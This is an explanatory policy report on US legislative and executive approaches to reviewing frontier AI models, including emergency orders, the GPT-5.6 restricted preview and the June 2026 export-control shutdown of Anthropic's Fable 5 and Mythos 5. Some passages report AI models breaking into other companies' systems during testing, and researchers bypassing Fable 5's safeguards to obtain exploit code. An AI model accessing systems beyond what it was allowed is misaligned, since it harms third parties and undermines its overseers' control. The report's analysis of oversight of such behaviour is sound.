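A verifier that reaches this conclusion on May 1 must report it by May 4. The Secretary has no deadline to respond and may do nothing. Normally the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on May 6, it takes effect at once. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A developer that asks on the last day, May 16, must get a ruling by June 15. The provisional order expires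 after 45 days, on June 20, which leaves the Secretary five days after that ruling to replace it with a final order. A final order issued on June 15 lasts until September 13. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new written finding.

The Secretary could also act without a warning from a verifier, and against a developer too small to need a verifier. The FRONTIER Act restored the partial restrictions that S. 5616 had dropped, so an order could either suspend a model completely or restrict particular users, uses or channels of access. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison. A court could review a final order, but until one was issued it could interfere with a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

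The word "imminent" may limit this power less than it seems to. The bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as a sufficiently dangerous model exists, even if nobody expects an attack this year. A court might well reject that reading, but if it didn't, the emergency power would become a general power to restrict dangerous models.

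The bill would also have limited the government's power by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models. Under the bill, a developer facing such an order could have asked a court to declare it unenforceable. But the clause applied only when the government cited that risk, so a Secretary who gave another reason, such as a foreign rival copying the model, might have avoided it.

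### Must anyone decide before a release?

Sexton objected that neither of the two House texts required anyone to decide, before a model reached the public, whether to block it. This is right for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, except that a large developer's framework had to explain how the developer would use its test results to decide whether to deploy.

The report on a new model could come out at the same time as the model. The verifier's reports were due at set intervals regardless of when models were released, so a verifier that reported on January 10 might not owe another report until July 10. A lab could launch a new model on January 11. The verifier would have to file a supplement if the launch undermined its earlier conclusions, but it would first have to notice that, and the model would already be out.

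In the bill's defense, a good verifier would often know about a model long before launch, because its work covered internal use. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, and the Secretary's emergency power covered models still in development. The government could therefore have blocked a release in advance, but the bill did not require it to review the model first.

The lack of a required decision matters even if the power to intervene exists, because the public could not tell whether a released model had been examined and allowed, as it could under a system that requires a decision. Under the July bill, an examined model and an unexamined one would have looked the same from outside. An order in the second week could still shut off a hosted model, but not one whose weights were public. The bill could treat publishing an existing model's weights as a "substantial modification",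 but this only required a new report, which the developer could post along with the weights.

The bill had a second gap, which may be worse than the one Third Way found. If the verifier concluded that a developer's precautions were inadequate but the danger was not imminent, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion, and the developer would have to send the government a report by day 30. The bill set fines for a developer that failed to respond, but none for one that responded and then did too little, unless the Under Secretary's regulations made the corrections compulsory. Without such regulations, a developer could have kept selling a model that its own verifier had judged unsafe, as long as it met the reporting deadlines.

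### Agencies that could refuse

Third Way wanted a mandatory decision before each model's release but left open who should make it. Sexton suggested either CAISI or private verifiers. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but government agencies can take years to act, and a future President could misuse the authority. With either reviewer, a model that failed the review could not be released to the public. Decisions would be time-limited and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first so they could fix their systems before attackers had it.

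Sexton also wrote that the aim was not to give the government a standing veto over models. That's hard to reconcile with a rule that keeps a failed model off the market. The memo also makes the better argument that the White House already has such a veto in practice and uses it without rules.

Rasser, an executive at the Special Competitive Studies Project, described the single agency in more detail. A new body with CAISI as its technical core would give each frontier model a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. If someone reported a credible and acute threat from a model, the agency would have 72 hours to assess the claim and could then impose a temporary order, followed by a full written decision within 30 days.

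These 72 hours are for the government's own review, while the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act are for a private verifier's report. Three days may be too short to judge a frontier model, since developers spend months probing their own. Rasser answers that the agency would only have to check one specific claim, such as a new way around the safeguards, against results it already had from the 30-day review. That is plausible for a claim someone can reproduce, but it works less well for a danger the first review never tested, because the agency would have no baseline.

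The proposal matched the remedy to the problem:

| What the agency finds | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Release with conditions, fewer users, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
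| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

This is much closer to a CFIUS mitigation agreement than anything in S. 5616 is. If the agency has not finished by day 30, the developer could presumably release the model on day 31, because Rasser put the burden of proof on the government and wanted orders to lapse when it missed a deadline.

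The whole design depends on the agency's independence, which the proposal would protect through fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, cooling-off periods before officials could join the industry, several competing evaluators, and an expiration date unless Congress renewed the agency. Congress would fund it from general appropriations, because an agency funded by industry fees may come to see the industry as its customer.

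ControlAI chose fees, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration, arguing that they would make the regulator act promptly. Its regulator would also step in much earlier. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which it submitted to the White House, called for three licenses:

- A training license for any model that would take more than 10^25 operations, with a plan for managing its risks and shutting it down.
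- A compute license for data centers above 10^17 operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
- An application license for anyone building a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval for products similar to ones that already had a license.

A data center at the compute threshold would need more than three years at full speed to train a model at the training threshold, so the second license would cover many operators who could not build a frontier model alone. The regulator would also forbid some capabilities, including AI that improves other AI and AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Most developers would see this as a ban on their main goal, and ControlAI intends it as one because it thinks nobody knows how to control such a system.

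A committee of Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties, serving staggered terms, would run the regulator, unlike CFIUS, whose members speak for their departments. A footnote lists the CFIUS-like body as one of several places where Congress might put the regulator instead, along with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. It also rules out the Defense Department, on the same legal grounds as the intelligence agencies.

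The Trump administration was less worried about giving intelligence officials a leading role. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

### Officials inside the labs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper from November, proposes a scale for AI like the government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and its hazard categories for nuclear facilities. Each level or category has required safeguards. The national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

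Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while a model was still in training. This would solve the scheduling problem in the FRONTIER Act, because on-site examiners would not have to wait for a six-month report or a filing. But examiners who spend years with the same engineers may start to adopt their views.

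The framework does not cover the decision Third Way cares most about, which is whether a release can go ahead. Its examiners "identify and address" risks, but it does not specify who could stop a release or whether a company must wait for the examiners to finish.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made similar proposals that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of the other proposals has a pause at that point. The pause matters because a model can speed up the development of its successor without ever being released, and a review that begins with a release would miss this.

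David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and its rivals can't. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that volunteers for regulation, since a rich lab can bear testing and delays relatively easily, and a slower race helps whoever is ahead. But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large risk to take for a competitive advantage. Even if the charge is right, the rules might still work. It makes more sense to ask who writes the standards, who pays the examiners and whether small developers are exempt. The same questions apply to OpenAI's blueprint, under which the regulated company would keep the final decision.

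ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government, not companies, must set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, and for evaluations both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one.

### Congress by December 2026

The senators were already working on a bill, which was due within days, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The next day, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote was likely soon.

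In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles instead of a bill. They included mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Its July text would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

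It has two new competitors, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described on December 4. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which no advanced model could be released without approval. That directly answers Third Way's objection and brings back the license that Romney and the other senators dropped in 2024.

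### What a committee would change

| Proposal | Who reviews | Who decides on a release | What triggers review | Must the release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | The developer | More than 10^26 operations | Until the developer joins the program |
| OpenAI | CAISI | The developer | Planned release of a top model | Until the test ends or the deadline passes |
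| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private verifier, for the largest developers | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary steps in | The calendar, new evidence or an official request | No |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | The regulator | Planned release of an advanced model | Yes |
| Sexton | CAISI or private verifiers | The reviewer | Training volume and capability | Yes |
| Rasser | New agency, with outside evaluators | The agency | Planned release, or a credible threat | Yes, for 30 days |
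| ControlAI | New regulator | The regulator | Training above 10^25 operations | Yes, and so must the training |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners in the labs | Left open | Work on the most advanced models | Left open |
| Amodei | Outside testers and evaluators in the labs | The government could block risky training | Work on frontier models | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |

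Of these designs, only ControlAI's lets departments share power over individual releases, and only as an option in a footnote. The July FRONTIER Act concentrated power the most. Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce had to consult only the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary had appointed and could overrule. A Secretary with a grudge against a company, or a bad tip about one, would not have had to show the evidence to anyone in another department until after the order took effect.

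A committee would help with that, because if the Energy Department thought the evidence was weak, it could put its dissent in writing, as CFIUS members do, and a court or Congress might later read it. A committee would offer less protection against a President. The members of CFIUS are mostly Cabinet secretaries, who serve at the President's pleasure, so nine of them might be no more independent than one. ControlAI's commissioners or Rasser's fixed terms would offer more protection, provided the courts let Congress limit the President's power to fire the officials involved.

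Review by nine agencies would cause delay and blur responsibility, problems that S. 5616 avoided by leaving the decision to one official. The agencies would struggle to assess a threat together in 72 hours.

The November framework has the departments write the hazard scale together and leaves individual models to the examiners, which could provide some of the benefit without the delay. Writing the scale requires people who know about bombs, germs and computer networks, but no company has to wait for a decision while they debate it. Congress could combine this with an agency like Rasser's, let the agency's head act alone in an emergency, and require the other departments to put their views on the record before a longer order replaces a temporary one.

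## What review of new models does the US government carry out now?

While these bills were pending in Congress, the Trump administration set up its own review. In the summer of 2026, federal officials worked with developers on several frontier models before their public release and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch. The only public rules for the review take up less than a page of an executive order. The White House finished a fuller framework in August but kept it private, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

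### What the executive order provides

The Commerce Department was already testing some models by agreement with their developers. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the administration was preparing an executive order in response.

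Trump abandoned the first draft of the AI executive order in May, and the White House never released it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the draft would have given the government access to a model for 90 days. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might get in the way of the American lead over China, according to CBS News.

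On June 2, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a framework.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. It must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute. The Director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting a slightly different group that leaves out Commerce.

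In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called having an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI a significant choice. ControlAI advised against it.

Unlike the threshold of 10^26 operations in S. 5616, a capability test doesn't go out of date when developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, which was MIRI's worry. But although a developer can count its own operations, it can't run a secret test, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

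The order's benchmark also measures only hacking ability, while the Senate bill also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but wrote poor malware would apparently fall below the order's threshold.

The framework is voluntary, and the order lists what developers would be able to do under it:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
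- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- Work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a lab planned to give its partners a model on September 1, it could give the government access from August 2. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists this part of the order as one of two notable changes from the May draft.

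The order is meant to give the partners early access so they can protect critical infrastructure before attackers can use the same models to find software vulnerabilities. Another section directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks newly found vulnerabilities and helps distribute patches. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. In a memo for Third Way, Sexton wanted trusted defenders to get access first for the same reason.

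The order doesn't require the government to make a decision when the 30 days end. Officials don't have to write a report, and the developer doesn't have to wait for one. If a tester found an alarming capability during that period, the government could tell the developer and ask it to delay the release, but the order wouldn't give the government power to require a delay. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

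### The GPT-5.6 release

The government was negotiating over a release before it had a framework. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, June 25, 2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

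OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Chief executive Sam Altman posted that the company had been planning an open launch. About 20 partners got access, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

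It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, The Information reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If Altman's reported words are accurate, officials could veto individual customers, not just see who they were, which goes further than the order's plan to "collaborate" on selecting partners.

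OpenAI's own policy did not rule out a wider launch. In its tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed the model below the level of cyber risk it calls critical. It also admitted that such thresholds cannot capture every way someone might combine a model with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

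Altman told CNBC that during the preview he had a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A source had confirmed the approval the day before. OpenAI announced the launch late on July 7 and opened the models to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune reported that OpenAI also said government leadership had given it a green light. The evidence for the approval therefore comes from the company and an anonymous source, and neither said what test GPT-5.6 had to pass.

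The order describes early access for the government and then for partners, and leaves the public launch to the developer. It has no "green light" step. In this case the government asked for the partner stage and then apparently decided when it should end. Third Way wanted a law to require this decision, but here nobody had to explain it.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer networks. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability" within weeks.

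Google then gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, the company said on July 21. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists this case alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House briefed staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The order had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the main labs had not seen its details before that meeting. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror the reviews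 already under way.

The order does not require the White House to publish the framework, and three sources told Axios that it did not plan to (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and does not appear to have been published since.

On August 4, Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents of the White House's AI vetting plan, citing anonymous sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three sources of its own for the exemption of open-weight models.

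| Question | In the order's text | Reported about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified cyber threshold, as the NSA Director determines | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Does it cover open-weight models? | The text makes no exception for them | No |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
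| How does it protect the model? | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, limits on which employees have access, and detailed access logs |
| Who does the reviewing? | The text names no reviewer for a particular release | Various officials, instead of a single office |
| What version should a developer share? | The text leaves this open | One as close as possible to the public release |

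The two definitions of a covered model don't quite match. The order's definition is based on hacking ability, while "national security risks" could include many other risks. Officials may use the cyber benchmark to identify those risks, and then the definitions wouldn't conflict. But if officials can add other risks as they see fit, the government could still want to review a model that easily passed the cyber test.

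People who otherwise disagree about AI objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It also notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related criticism, that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

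Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which attacks the NSA worries about. Neither reason applies to publishing the review procedure, including who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens when they disagree. Treasury publishes all of that for CFIUS, even though it keeps companies' filings confidential.

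Suppose a startup that was not at the August meeting finishes a powerful closed model in October. It would have to ask the government whether the model counts as state of the art and what volunteering would commit the company to. An invited competitor already knows the security terms and can build the 30 days into its launch plans. The framework may not cover the startup at all, since Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

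Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the government reviewed a particular model, because the order does not require anyone to announce a review or its result. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, the order gave users no way to find out whether the government had tested the models first or asked for changes. People know about the GPT-5.6 preview largely because OpenAI publicly complained about it.

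### Is the review voluntary?

The review appears to be voluntary. Some vendors' blog posts claim that it became mandatory in August, but the official record does not support this. The agencies wrote the framework under Section 3 of the order, and Section 3(c) denies them any authority under that section to create a mandatory requirement. CBS News still described the framework as voluntary in September. A President could try to impose a requirement with a new order, but that order would need some other legal basis.

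The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers can't refuse review in practice. It says the President decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that these steps together amount to licensing even though no single one does. In its view, the use of export controls against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, and OpenAI accepted restrictions two weeks later. Writers at the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the right, reached a similar view, so the criticism doesn't come only from the President's opponents.

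The administration responds by pointing to the text of the order, which creates no license. Officials call the framework voluntary, which is accurate as a description of the order. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes and leaves every other federal power over AI companies unchanged. The Center therefore overstates the legal conflict when it sees a stark contradiction between Section 3(c) and the export controls that Commerce imposed ten days later.

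That same limit makes the administration's answer less reassuring than it sounds. The order can't punish a lab for refusing, but the lab still has to worry about government powers that the order doesn't affect. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That works on a company with federal contracts and American data centers but, as the same source pointed out, does nothing about a Chinese developer.

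OpenAI's conduct fits the Center's account, since a company that felt free to launch would not normally describe a restricted preview as its best route to a launch. But OpenAI may have cooperated for reasons other than fear of export controls. It may have wanted to help write the rules, or thought the officials' concerns were reasonable, as it had its own doubts about its thresholds. The real test of whether review is voluntary would be how the government responded if a major American lab turned down a request and released its model anyway.

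Until a lab tries to skip the review, it is probably most accurate to say that no law requires it but no sensible lab would count on being able to avoid it. Ropes & Gray warned of something similar in June, writing that the order's review periods and partner lists could harden into "de facto compliance expectations".

The Center worries more about abuse. In its hypothetical examples, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic one, or holds up one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the President's family has invested. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but the administration was also fighting the company in court over a Defense Department effort to label it a supply chain risk. Without published criteria, Anthropic could not easily tell whether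 the action was motivated by security or by a grudge, and an honest official could not easily prove that it was motivated by security.

The Center wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This proposal is fairly close to the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, which the Center calls an early attempt to address the problem.

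Others oppose any such government review, including the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Trump's reason for rejecting the May draft, that it might make the country lose its lead over China, is also an argument against review. To opponents, better procedures would only make the review more permanent. But the government also has other powers over AI companies, and it used one of them on Anthropic without waiting for a framework. Scrapping the framework would leave those powers in place, with even less process governing their use.

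### The White House accord

The administration added a second set of promises on September 29, when Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

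The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates from the White House statement:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls.
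- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls have to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and make sure that they don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as a White House statement put it (quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This presumably refers to the summer's accidents. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches, and Meta disclosed one in August that happened during safety testing.

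Those accidents show why the accord could matter even though it involves no review of releases. A model that breaks into another company's systems during testing does its damage before the developer offers it to anyone. The executive order's framework encourages companies to share models that are nearly finished, so a review under it would tend to come too late. Internal controls, if they work, could catch the problem earlier.

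The promises are still loose. Stan points out that the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone had examined a model. The companies say only that they will "aim" to hold the board meetings. The accord's auditors don't need the government license that the FRONTIER Act would require of verifiers, so each company chooses who checks it.

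### How close is this to CFIUS?

Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House science office all have roles in both CFIUS and the executive order. Section 3 of the order doesn't name three other CFIUS members, the Energy, State and Justice departments, but it allows coordination with other agencies.

The departments also don't function as a committee, because the order doesn't provide for a lead agency on each case or for written dissents. With GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request, and two Cabinet secretaries took part in the talks. The order assigns its only formal decision to the Director of the NSA. A company could not tell from the order whose approval it needed, although OpenAI may have known.

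Like most CFIUS filings, the review is voluntary, but a developer that submits a model gets nothing like the CFIUS safe harbor. Officials could have approved GPT-5.6 in July and asked OpenAI to restrict it again in August. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

The CFIUS statute also sets deadlines by which the government must reach a conclusion, whereas the order's 30 days only limit how long the government has a model before the partners get it. Restricting GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners worked rather like a mitigation agreement, but the order doesn't provide for a binding contract, an agency to monitor compliance or a penalty for a breach.

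A new President could revoke Executive Order 14409 immediately, as happened to President Biden's order on AI in 2025, but couldn't cancel CFIUS the same way because it rests on a statute. The order also gives the government no power to stop a release, so the government has to rely on other laws to enforce its requests, as it did in June with export control law.

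## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models show?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night. The department lifted the requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. The US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, and no court appears to have decided whether the law allows it.

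### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer networks. Fable 5's users therefore had a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the safeguards were meant to stop them from using that ability.

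Anthropic had given government officials a preview and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

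Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and it took effect immediately.

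The letter covered only foreign persons, wherever they were. That included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

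### How bad was the bypass?

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside the company's. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

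Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, the shutdown kept nothing useful from attackers, who could still use the other models. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and the government did not publish evidence that would let an outsider check it.

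The comparison also doesn't fully address what an official might have feared on June 12. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a trick that gets past one safeguard might lead to one that gets past the rest, and that would have been hard to rule out three days after the launch. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so if one were enough for a recall, nobody could launch a new model.

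Both arguments have some force, because nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be before the government steps in. Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score close to zero on what it adds to existing tools. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher, but the two sides would at least have been using the same criteria.

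### What Anthropic agreed to

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide it to a list of trusted American organizations and their foreign employees, as well as to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the model that stayed off, so officials may have cared mainly about who was using the models, since they could approve a list of organizations but not the whole public.

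Four days later, Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary industry standard, though some of what it promised was already happening.

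These promises look rather like a CFIUS mitigation agreement. However, the public knows about them mainly from Anthropic's blog post, which mentions no penalty for breaking them and no agency to monitor them. It is also unclear who checked the technical claims. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Both could be true if the tests came before or after the stoppage.

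### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, but one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

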